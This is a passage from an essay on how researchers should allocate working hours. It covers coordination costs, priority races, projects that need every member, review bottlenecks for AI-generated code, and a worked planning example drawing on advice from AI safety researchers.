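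Habryka also arrives at 80, but he describes it as the point where the last employee adds nothing, because keeping everyone in sync with her takes 0.5 × 80 = 40 hours a week, as many as she works. This calculation leaves out the time she spends keeping up with everyone else. If everyone spends half an hour a week on each person, as he assumes, the team's useful hours stop growing at 40 people and reach zero at 80.

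Readers of the post disagreed about whether the time spent on coordination grows with the square of the number of people. One objected that a meeting of *n* people needs only *n* updates, but others replied that all *n* people have to sit through each one. With three-minute updates, a meeting of 10 lasts half an hour and uses 5 hours of working time, while a meeting of 20 lasts an hour and uses 20 hours. Another reader thought Habryka had understated the problem, because a team gains the hours of its newest member but loses hours of its average member, which may be worth more.

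The formula gives increasing returns to longer hours only if the size of the team changes. The table keeps *c* at half an hour.

| Hours per person | Useful hours, team of 40 | Useful hours, best team size | People needed for 600 useful hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 800 | 800 (40 people) | 20 |
| 50 | 1,200 | 1,250 (50 people) | 14 |
| 60 | 1,600 | 1,800 (60 people) | 11 |

A team of 40 doubles its output when its members work 60 hours a week instead of 40, because updates take 20 hours of each person's week either way. Each hour from the 41st to the 60th adds the same amount, so returns are constant. If the team can also grow, the first ten extra hours per person add 450 hours of research a week and the next ten add 550, so returns increase.

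Habryka mainly has the last column in mind. When the workload is fixed, people who work longer need fewer colleagues and spend less time on updates, so the team's total working time falls from 800 hours to 700 and then to 660. The saving shrinks from 100 hours for the first ten extra hours per person to 40 for the next ten.

Habryka's figures show a steeper pattern. In his example, a business has 400 employees and an hour of effective work is worth $100. Each employee produces about $300 a week in the first 30 hours, $700 in the next 10 and $1,667 in the 20 after that. Coordination takes up the first 20 hours. If the number of employees stays at 400, the formula instead gives $1,000, $1,000 and $2,000, or $100 for every hour after the 20th. His figures match 100(*h* − 20)²/*h*, which subtracts the 20 hours and then reduces the remainder by the share of the week that coordination takes. He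 appears to have deducted coordination twice, and the second deduction produces the increasing returns in this example.

Large organisations avoid much of this loss by dividing into departments, as Habryka acknowledges. If 80 people form eight teams of ten, each person spends 5 hours keeping up with her own team. If the eight team leaders spend another 4 hours keeping up with one another, about 2,770 useful hours remain, compared with none when everybody keeps up with everybody. But people then know less about other teams' work, which may matter a good deal in research.

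He also lists cases where he expects diminishing returns. One is work that needs little coordination, if it takes time from work that needs a lot. Another is a market where distribution is expensive and better quality brings in less and less. A third is work on one input to a project when the bottleneck is something else that the person can't help with. The last is a reward that matters less the more of it someone has, as money often does. Even at Lightcone, he writes, staff will often want to put only modest effort into a project.

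Habryka concludes from the model, with many caveats, that people who can shift effort between periods of their lives should work very intensely in their twenties and thirties and much less later. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who estimated that a good programmer at a start-up could be 36 times as productive as in an ordinary corporate job. Longer hours account for only a factor of 2 in that estimate. The rest comes from better focus, the absence of a middle manager and being more able than the corporate job requires, so the estimate provides little evidence about returns to hours.

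He warns his staff that, as their boss, he has many reasons to conclude that they should work harder for him. He advises them to be wary of anyone who urges them to drop other responsibilities for one project. He also supports their spending two or three weeks a year on trial at other organisations, because he thinks finding the right work matters more than how hard they work at it. His coordination argument gives a researcher no reason to expect her next hour to be worth more than her last if her team will stay the same size whatever she does.

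### Racing to be first

Habryka's other main reason is competition in which the best performer takes the whole prize. If identical rivals all put in 99% of the possible effort, someone who stops at 98% gets nothing. Her returns jump from zero to the full prize once she does more than her rivals. If the prize is worth 100 and her only rival stops after 50 hours, her first 50 hours are worth nothing and the 51st is worth 100.

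But the rival faces the same curve and can respond by working a 52nd hour. If other work is worth 1 per hour, they are jointly worse off once they have worked more than 100 hours in total, although each still has a reason to continue. If she can't see the rival's progress, her chance of winning rises gradually with her hours, and her expected returns are often S-shaped, as they are for one person working towards an uncertain threshold.

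A reader of the post suggested a related effect for work that people judge on a scale with a maximum. Someone who sees a perfect score will infer that the true quality may be even higher, so going from 99% to 100% can be worth more than going from 98% to 99%. Much of that gain is in the author's reputation, and the work itself may be hardly more useful.

The same problem affects the prize for being first. Suppose a result would be worth 10 a month to a field from the day it is published. A researcher could produce it in 100 hours, which would be worth 100 if she spent them on other work, but a rival will publish the same result two months after she would. She may get nearly all the credit for being first, while the field gets the result only two months sooner, which is worth 20. Even if her early announcement spares the rival his last 60 hours of work, valued at the same rate as hers, the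 total benefit is 80, less than the 100 she gave up. If nobody else would have found the result for two years, her 100 hours would be worth 240.

Coming first can also matter because the rival may be careless or keep the result secret, or because the first method may become a standard that is hard to replace. A second result has some value too, as a check on the first. But these benefits depend on the case, and the size of the prize is a poor measure of any of them.

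Scientists tend to overestimate the rewards for coming first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied races in structural biology, which they identified using a public archive where researchers deposit protein structures. They counted teams as racing if they worked independently and at the same time on identical or very similar projects. The losing teams were less likely to publish in top journals, and their work received 21% fewer citations. In a 2023 version of the paper, Hill and Stein estimated that losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, and concluded that these races are not winner-takes-all.

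Scientists surveyed by Hill and Stein guessed, on average, that they had a 27% chance of being beaten to a result and would lose 59% of citations if that happened, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*. The actual chance was 3%. Multiplying each chance by the loss gives an expected loss of about 16% of citations on the scientists' guesses and 0.6% on the measured figures. Someone who rushes because of the higher estimate therefore gives up quality to avoid a much smaller expected loss.

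Many researchers seem to rush. Hill and Stein's model in *Race to the Bottom* predicts that the projects with the greatest potential attract the most entrants, and so are the most rushed and have the lowest quality. In the archive of protein structures, teams in the most competitive races deposited their structures two months sooner than teams working on less important proteins.

Citations can mislead the losing team too. If the winning paper gets 100 citations, the losing one still gets about 79, so the second team's work looks worthwhile even if it only confirmed a structure the field already had.

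Duplication wastes less when success is unlikely. If two people try the same problem and each has a 90% chance of solving it, the second raises the chance of a solution by only 9 percentage points, whereas working on a different problem of the same difficulty would have added 90. If each has a 10% chance, the second person still adds 9 points, compared with 10 on a different problem. A researcher should therefore check whether anyone else is running a routine experiment before she starts it, but worry less about duplicating work that is unlikely to succeed. The calculation assumes that the two attempts fail for unrelated reasons. If both people would use the same method, the second adds less.

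### Projects that need everyone

Another person's work makes a researcher's own work less valuable in a race, but more valuable when a project needs more people than have joined so far. Suppose ten researchers each have a free month and can choose among ten projects. Each project is worth 100 if all ten join and nothing otherwise. Each researcher could instead work alone and produce something worth 2.

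Nobody has joined yet, so a researcher who compares marginal values finds that joining adds 0 and working alone adds 2. All ten reason this way, and together they produce 20 instead of 100. Project C had a similar problem, because its first three hours were worth nothing. One person could solve that by planning four hours ahead, but no plan that one person can carry out is enough here.

Wanting to cooperate doesn't solve the problem either. If all ten people each pick a project at random, the chance that they all pick the same one is one in a billion. Even if there were only one project, joining would be better than working alone only if the chance that all nine others join is above 2%. If they decide independently, each of them must be at least 65% likely to join.

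Marginal values also mislead people once a project is under way. Suppose a project is worth 100 but fails if any of its ten members leaves. Each member then has a marginal value of 100, which adds up to 1,000 for a project worth 100. If each could produce 15 by working alone, every member would compare 100 with 15 and stay, although the group would produce 150 by disbanding. The members have to compare the value of the whole project with the total they would produce separately.

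A conditional pledge makes that comparison easier to act on. Each researcher promises to join a project if the other nine do the same. If too few sign, she loses nothing because she continues her own work. She can sign for several projects at once, as long as everyone agrees to start the first one that reaches ten signatures. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way when they collect money only if a project reaches its target. The pledges have to be credible, since one person who drops out later wastes everyone else's month. They also work less well if a project needs only nine of the ten, because each person may then hope to be the one who stays out.

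A focal point is an option that stands out, so people can expect one another to choose it even if they can't talk. It might be the first project on a shared list, or one a respected colleague has just recommended. Focal points take almost no effort to use, but they fail easily. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, cited in *Too many charities?* (Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi, 2013), warn in the title of their article that even a minute difference in payoffs may lead to large coordination failures. Ten researchers who each slightly prefer their own project could fail to coordinate for this reason.

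In *Donor coordination in project funding*, an experiment published in 2015, Corazzini and colleagues had participants contribute to projects that each paid off only if the contributions to it reached a minimum. Having several projects to choose from made coordination harder and discouraged people from giving, and total donations and the number of successful projects could both fall as the number of projects rose. In *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods*, Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani let donors give through an intermediary, as people do when they donate to a community fund that divides the money among charities. A research director who assigns all ten people to one project has a role similar to the intermediary's.

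A field with eleven good ideas for projects that each need ten people may therefore gain more from a shortlist than from another proposal. Neglect is also a poor guide to which project to join, as it was on the S-shaped curve. One person may add the most by joining a project that already has nine of its ten members, and the least by joining one that has none.

### When reviewers can't keep up

Colleagues can also limit the value of an hour when they work on different stages of the same process. Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours a week running ten experiments, which take 4 hours each. A colleague reviews each experiment before anyone uses the results. A review takes 5 hours and he has 20 hours a week for reviewing, so he completes four. Review is the bottleneck, the stage that limits the output of the whole process. An 11th experiment would add no usable results, while 5 more hours of review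 would add one. After ten weeks, 60 experiments are waiting for review, which would take him 15 weeks.

If they could divide their 60 hours freely between the two stages, they would complete 60/9, or about 6.7, experiments a week. If an AI system made running experiments four times as fast and nobody changed jobs, the researcher would run 40 experiments a week and her colleague would still review four. If they again divided their hours freely, they would complete ten. Even if running an experiment took no time, they could complete only 12.

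Extra experiments still have a little value if she can tell which ones deserve a review. If quality is normally distributed, the best four of ten experiments are on average 0.89 standard deviations better than a random four. An 11th experiment raises this to 0.96. Because of the bottleneck, she is then repeating an attempt and keeping the best results, which has diminishing returns.

Two studies from 2026 follow software development through such stages. The first, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), examined a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds the changes to the main code.

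The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many, including requests that were never merged. He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and found a 1.46-fold increase. They are more confident of the direction than of the size, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

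The requests also became larger, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The company handled 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved twice as many requests without comment as before.

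The company therefore raised its output partly by relaxing the stage that would have limited it. In the example, this would mean running an automatic check on the six experiments the colleague has no time for and counting them as finished. Whether that is a good idea depends on the quality of the check. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. These rough measures would miss defects that take months to appear and code that is hard to maintain. Research results often lack even that safeguard, because nobody reverses a wrong conclusion until someone notices the error.

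The second study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), follows work to a later stage. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, and for agents that write code while the developer supervises. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version the developer publishes for others to use.

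| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The effects shrink at almost every step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues summarise this as a 180% rise in commits that leads to a 30% rise in releases, but only the 180% includes the work of unsupervised agents. These agents can't publish releases, so the study has no release figure for them. Without them, commits rise by about 145%, which is still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

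The figure for releases is also the least certain. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted the tool, and the effect was still growing gradually, as expected if releases take months to prepare. The study covers only activity in public projects, so it can't show what happens inside companies.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. At σ = 0, the scarcer input alone sets the output, as in the example with four reviews. They estimate σ at 0.25, which is close to that case. If human effort stays the same and the earlier stage's output rises by a factor *A*, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

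[θ*A*^(−3) + 1 − θ]^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when its input from the earlier stage rises by 1%. With θ = 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the output of the next stage by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. In practice people can move their effort to the later stages, so the model shows what happens before they adapt.

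Demirer and colleagues found that more releases didn't bring more use, either. Across four large marketplaces for apps and other software, the number of new applications rose overall, but their total use in the first three months after release did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The data don't show which, but in both cases the number of apps is a bad guide to their value.

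Interviewed by Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer recommends making teams smaller and moving people to the later stages. Smaller teams also reduce the coordination overhead that concerns Habryka. A researcher often can't move to the later stages by herself, since she can't independently review her own experiments, but she can make them easier to review. If she spends two more hours on each experiment, documenting the code and writing up the checks she has run, and this cuts a review from 5 hours to 3, she will run fewer than seven experiments a week instead of ten. Her colleague will then have time to review all of them.

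## Choosing the next task: a worked example

When projects have thresholds, deadlines or uncertain outcomes, a researcher does better comparing whole blocks of work than single hours. A block is the smallest piece of work that produces something she or someone else can use, such as a finished review, a test with a clear answer or a submitted paper. She can plan in five steps.

1. List the blocks she could work on in the next few weeks, including ordinary work.
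2. For each one, note the hours it needs, when it starts to be useful, any date that matters, who is waiting for it and what an early test could reveal.
3. Divide the expected value of the whole block by the hours she expects to spend on it.
4. Choose a set of blocks that fits into the available time.
5. Review the plan after each test.

### The case

In this invented example, an AI safety researcher has 130 hours, and her ordinary work is worth 1 unit per hour. She also has four larger options.

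- A colleague can't continue until she reviews his code. The review takes 4 hours and is worth 20.
- A paper needs 50 more hours. It is worth 100 if she finishes it before a deadline 80 working hours away, and nothing otherwise.
- A 10-hour test of a new idea has a 20% chance of success. Success would open up 60 hours of follow-up work, worth 300 on completion.
- A report takes 60 hours and would be worth 150, but there is a 60% chance that AI labour will make it redundant. Its expected value is therefore 60, and it builds up evenly.

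| Block | Value of the first hour | Expected value of the block | Expected hours | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 5 | 20 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Test and follow-up | 0 | 60 | 22 | 2.7 |
| Paper | 0 | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Report | 1 | 60 | 60 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary work | 1 | – | – | 1.0 |

The test and any follow-up take 22 hours on average because she does the 60 hours of follow-up only one time in five. If she had to commit to all 70 hours in advance, the idea would be worth 0.86 per hour, less than ordinary work.

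If she ranks tasks by the value of the next hour, she does the review but never starts the paper or the test. She spends the other 126 hours on the report and ordinary work, for a total value of 146. This total assumes that the value of the review is spread evenly over its 4 hours. Strictly, the first hour is worth nothing, because her colleague can't continue until she has finished the review, so she would skip it too and end up with 130.

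A better plan is to spend the first 64 hours on the review, the test and the paper. If the test succeeds, she spends 60 of the remaining 66 hours on the follow-up, and if it fails, she writes the report. Either way, she spends the last 6 hours on ordinary work. Her total is 426 if the test succeeds and 186 if it fails, or 234 on average.

The gain is relative to 130 hours of ordinary work, which would be worth 130. The review takes 4 of those hours and is worth 20, a gain of 16. The paper takes 50 hours and is worth 100, a gain of 50. The test takes 10 hours and has a 20% chance of raising the value of 60 hours of work from 60 to 300, an expected gain of 0.2 × 240 − 10 = 38. The report gains nothing because it is worth the same per hour as ordinary work.

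She should still leave the report until last, because by then she may know more about what AI systems can do. If she knew for certain whether they would make the report redundant, she would write it only when they wouldn't, and those 60 hours would be worth 96 on average instead of 60.

### Planning the time as a set

Choosing tasks from the table in order of value per hour would also have led her to the better plan, but only because she has time for everything. The best plan changes when she has less time.

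| Hours available | Best plan | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Review, paper, 6 hours of ordinary work | 126 |
| 100 | Review and test, then the follow-up if the test succeeds or the paper if it fails, then ordinary work | 194 |
| 130 | Review, test and paper, then the follow-up or the report, then ordinary work | 234 |

With 60 hours, the test has a higher value per hour than the paper, but it is useless because she has no time for the follow-up. If she ran the test anyway, she would not have time for the paper either and would end up with 66. With 100 hours, she has time for the paper or the follow-up but not both, so she should run the test first to decide whether to write the paper.

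With 130 hours, she writes the paper whatever the test shows, so the order wouldn't matter if her estimates were exact, but they probably aren't. If her errors on task times are normally distributed and average 30%, like Steinhardt's in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, she has an 80% chance of finishing the paper on time if she does the test first and a 92% chance if she writes the paper first. She should probably write the paper first and let the follow-up run past the end of the period if necessary.

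If she had to fix her whole plan in advance, her best use of 130 hours would be the review, the paper and ordinary work, for a total of 196. Being able to revise the plan after the test is therefore worth 38. Computer scientists compare fixed and adaptive plans in "knapsack" problems, where someone packs items of uncertain size into a limited space. According to *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies* (2025), the best adaptive plan in the standard problem beats the best fixed plan by at most a constant factor. In the variant the paper introduces, the advantage has no such limit, even for a planner who fixes the order of the items at the start and decides only when to stop. Reviewing the plan partway through can therefore be useful even if the researcher never reorders her list.

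### When to drop the paper

The 50 hours on the paper would be worth 50 elsewhere, so a paper worth 100 needs at least a 50% chance of meeting the deadline. This assumes she works all 50 hours before finding out whether she will make the deadline. If she could tell after 25 hours, she would lose only those 25 hours if she failed, and a 33% chance would be enough.

The chance she needs to justify continuing also falls as she works. With 20 hours to go, she gives up only 20 by continuing, so she should finish the paper unless her chance has dropped below 20%. If the test has succeeded and she can't do both the paper and the follow-up, each hour on the paper replaces an hour of follow-up worth 5. She should then drop the paper, even if she is sure to finish it, unless only a few hours remain.

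A late addition to a paper needs a much higher chance of success if failure would also lose the finished paper. *Stochastic Knapsack* (2026) compares two rules for someone who already has an item worth 1 and tries to add another worth *v*, which fits with probability *P*. Under the first rule, she loses only the new item if it doesn't fit, so her expected value is 1 + *vP* and trying can't hurt. Under the second, she loses both items, so her expected value is (1 + *v*)*P* and she should try only if *P* is above 1/(1 + *v*). Suppose an extra experiment would make her finished paper 20% more valuable, but she would have to rewrite the paper around it and might miss the deadline. The second rule applies, so she should add the experiment only if she is at least 83% sure that she will finish in time. If she can keep the old version ready to submit, the first rule applies and she risks only the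 time she spends on the addition.

### How wrong the guesses can be

Most of the guesses can be well off without changing what she should do. The test is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 4%. If that chance is 20%, the test is worthwhile as long as the follow-up is worth more than 110. The exception is the 60% chance that AI makes the report redundant, because at exactly 60% the report is worth as much per hour as ordinary work. If the chance of redundancy is higher, she should do ordinary work instead, though her expected total is still 234. If it is lower, she should still write the report when the test fails. If it is below 20%, the report is worth more per hour than the paper, so she should spend her spare time on the report even if the test succeeds.

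Several errors together are more dangerous. If the test's chance of success and the value of the follow-up are both half what she thinks, the test gains 9 but uses up 10, a net loss of 1. A researcher who is excited about an idea may well overestimate both.

Choosing the best of many guesses makes this worse, because the highest score often belongs to the option she has overestimated most. *Feedback wanted*, a forum post, describes a list of 130 small AI safety ideas, all of which its author scored with a home-made system. If the ideas were equally good and their scores differed only through random error, the top one would still appear about 2.6 standard deviations better than average. The top 12 came out with similar scores, so the author asked readers which ones other people were already working on. The scoring was still useful for discarding bad ideas. *Feedback wanted* reports that most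 of the ideas had seemed fine at first but turned out to be "pretty bad upon further inspection".

Time estimates are the easiest guesses to improve. Steinhardt suggests dividing work into pieces of 20 minutes to 2 hours, estimating how long each will take, and recording the actual times in a daily log. He says this improves estimates within a few weeks. There is no similar exercise for estimating the value of a research result, and a researcher may not learn that value for years.

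More planning is not always worth the time. The plan in the example gains 88 over ranking tasks by their next hour, so it easily justifies a few hours of planning. But if she is choosing between two 10-hour tasks worth 1.0 and 1.1 per hour, the right choice gains only 1, and she would lose about that much by deliberating for an hour.

### When the marginal-hour rule is good enough

In many weeks, a researcher has no paper deadline and no promising test to run. She may have 40 small tasks of one to three hours each, such as fixing a plot, answering a question or rerunning an experiment with a new seed. If the tasks are independent and have no deadlines, she can rank them by value per hour and work down the list. She should finish each one before starting the next. When her time runs out, the total value of her finished tasks will fall short of the best possible by at most the value of one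 task.

The rule is still useful despite a few exceptions. She can first set aside time for work that has a threshold, a deadline or somebody waiting for it, then use the rule for the hours in between. In the example, this approach covers the 6 spare hours in every case.

### One large project and the rest done adequately

One reader summarized Habryka's post on coordination and competition, *Increasing returns to effort are common*, as two rules. The first is to have one big project at a time, where you are confident that returns rise faster than effort. The second is to put only modest effort into almost everything else.

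In *How I select alignment research projects*, an interview he gave as a researcher at Anthropic, Perez also advises most junior researchers against splitting their time between projects. He guesses that someone new who spends 20 hours a week on a project produces almost nothing, because keeping up with the code, papers and meetings takes all of that time. At 30 hours, about 10 are useful. So 40 hours on one project would leave 20 useful hours, while 20 hours on each of two would leave none. An experienced researcher who needs only 5 hours to keep up with each project loses much less by splitting, since she would have 35 useful hours with one project and 30 with two. The researcher in the example plans several projects but works on them one after another, so her plan is compatible with this advice.

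Cal Newport's *The Calculus of Remarkability* recommends putting limited time into the most ambitious projects a person can complete. Being able to complete the project matters a great deal when the value comes at the end. If the chance of finishing is 40%, the paper in the example is worth less than 50 hours of ordinary work.

Doing the rest adequately makes sense for tasks with diminishing returns, because she can stop once another hour on them is worth less than an hour of ordinary work. Holden Karnofsky gives an example from the charity evaluator GiveWell in *Useful vices for wicked problems*. When a new question came up during an investigation, he would ask whether the team wanted to spend another 100 hours on it or write down a best guess, list it under "questions for further investigation" and move on. Sometimes the team chose the 100 hours. But she can't stop early on a task with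 a threshold, because a quick review that misses the bug doesn't help her colleague.

### Keeping time for new ideas

If the researcher in the example had a second idea as good as the first, she should test it when the first test fails, which would raise her expected total from 234 to 256. The second test would gain less than the first (28 instead of 38) because she would no longer have time for both the paper and the follow-up. She would also have to run it before writing the paper. A third test would take her past the deadline.

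The fixed period of 130 hours makes exploration look less valuable than it is. By this accounting, a test in the final 60 hours is worth nothing, because there is no time left for the follow-up. But she will presumably still be doing research next month, when she could follow up on a good idea found in the last week.

Schulman (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, suggests setting aside a fixed amount of time, such as one day a week, for ideas unrelated to the main project. This would be 26 of the 130 hours, enough for two tests. He says the strategy makes sense to him but that he hasn't tried it.

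Perez describes a test of this kind. He was paying a company to write questions that would reveal undesirable tendencies in language models, such as a wish for power. This took about 20% of his time, and each round took a week. He then spent a weekend getting language models to write the questions instead. That produced hundreds of working tests, and he dropped his other project to continue with this one. People are more likely to remember successes than failures and to describe them in interviews, so this example is weak evidence of how often a weekend's test succeeds.

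### What safety researchers advise

Published advice is most consistent about testing early. In *My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) recommends choosing experiments by information gained per unit of time, which is also Steinhardt's rule. Nanda works on interpretability, where experiments are often quick, and he applies the rule mainly to the exploratory stage of a project. A researcher who is close to writing up may know enough to justify a slow experiment that settles the question. Perez considers it a warning sign if an experiment takes more than a day to produce a result, or if the first one needs a month of preparation. He makes exceptions for very good ideas and suggests that training models on human feedback may have been one.

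The test also has to be able to change the plan. In *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (Orpheus16 and danesherbs, 2023), Dane Sherburn asks whether any possible results would change his mind or whether he already knows what he will find. He also considers "leaveability", or how easily he could leave the project if it fails or something better turns up. In the worked example, being able to leave raises the value of the new idea from 0.86 to 2.7 per hour.

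Researchers disagree more about when to switch. Schulman thinks that people in machine learning more often switch too early than too late, since a promising new idea usually gives disappointing results at first too. Over several months, they should hit many small dead ends but spend most of their time on projects that produce something. Perez worries about projects that make some progress but never enough, and advises keeping a clear list of alternatives to compare them with. Both can be right, because Schulman is warning against abandoning promising ideas for newer ones, while Perez is warning against continuing mediocre ones without considering alternatives. *My Research Process* warns that some readers get stuck on one idea while others never commit to any, and advises them to follow only the advice that corrects their own habit.

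Nanda suggests a brief review at least once a day and a longer one each week, with planning kept separate from the work so that the researcher doesn't keep questioning the plan while carrying it out. Schulman rereads his research notebook every week or two and summarises it. Frequent reviews carry the risk, described earlier for risky projects, of overreacting to a few bad results. A daily review is safer if it covers only the next experiment and leaves the decision about whether to abandon the project for a fixed date.

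The sharpest dispute is over how to judge a project's value. Perez often starts with whatever seems quick to try in an area that other people consider important, and works out the purpose as he goes. One commenter on the interview called this a recipe for "very mediocre projects" that get published but that someone else would probably have done anyway. Perez replied that some existing research agendas are promising but understaffed, so one person who works quickly and well could double the amount of good work on an agenda. He added that his approach is wrong for anyone who thinks the existing agendas are poor. Schulman mostly recommends starting from a specific goal instead, partly because people who read the same papers tend to have the same ideas.

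Given this objection, the paper's value of 100 should count only what the field would lack without it. If there is more than a 50% chance that somebody else would publish the same result at about the same time, the paper is worth less than 50 and she should drop it, however sure she is of finishing. Perez recommends a half-hour conversation with anyone doing similar work, and finds that they are almost always working on a somewhat different problem. He also sends colleagues a two-page plan before he commits to a project. The most useful reply is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded, which estimates of hours or deadlines wouldn't have shown.
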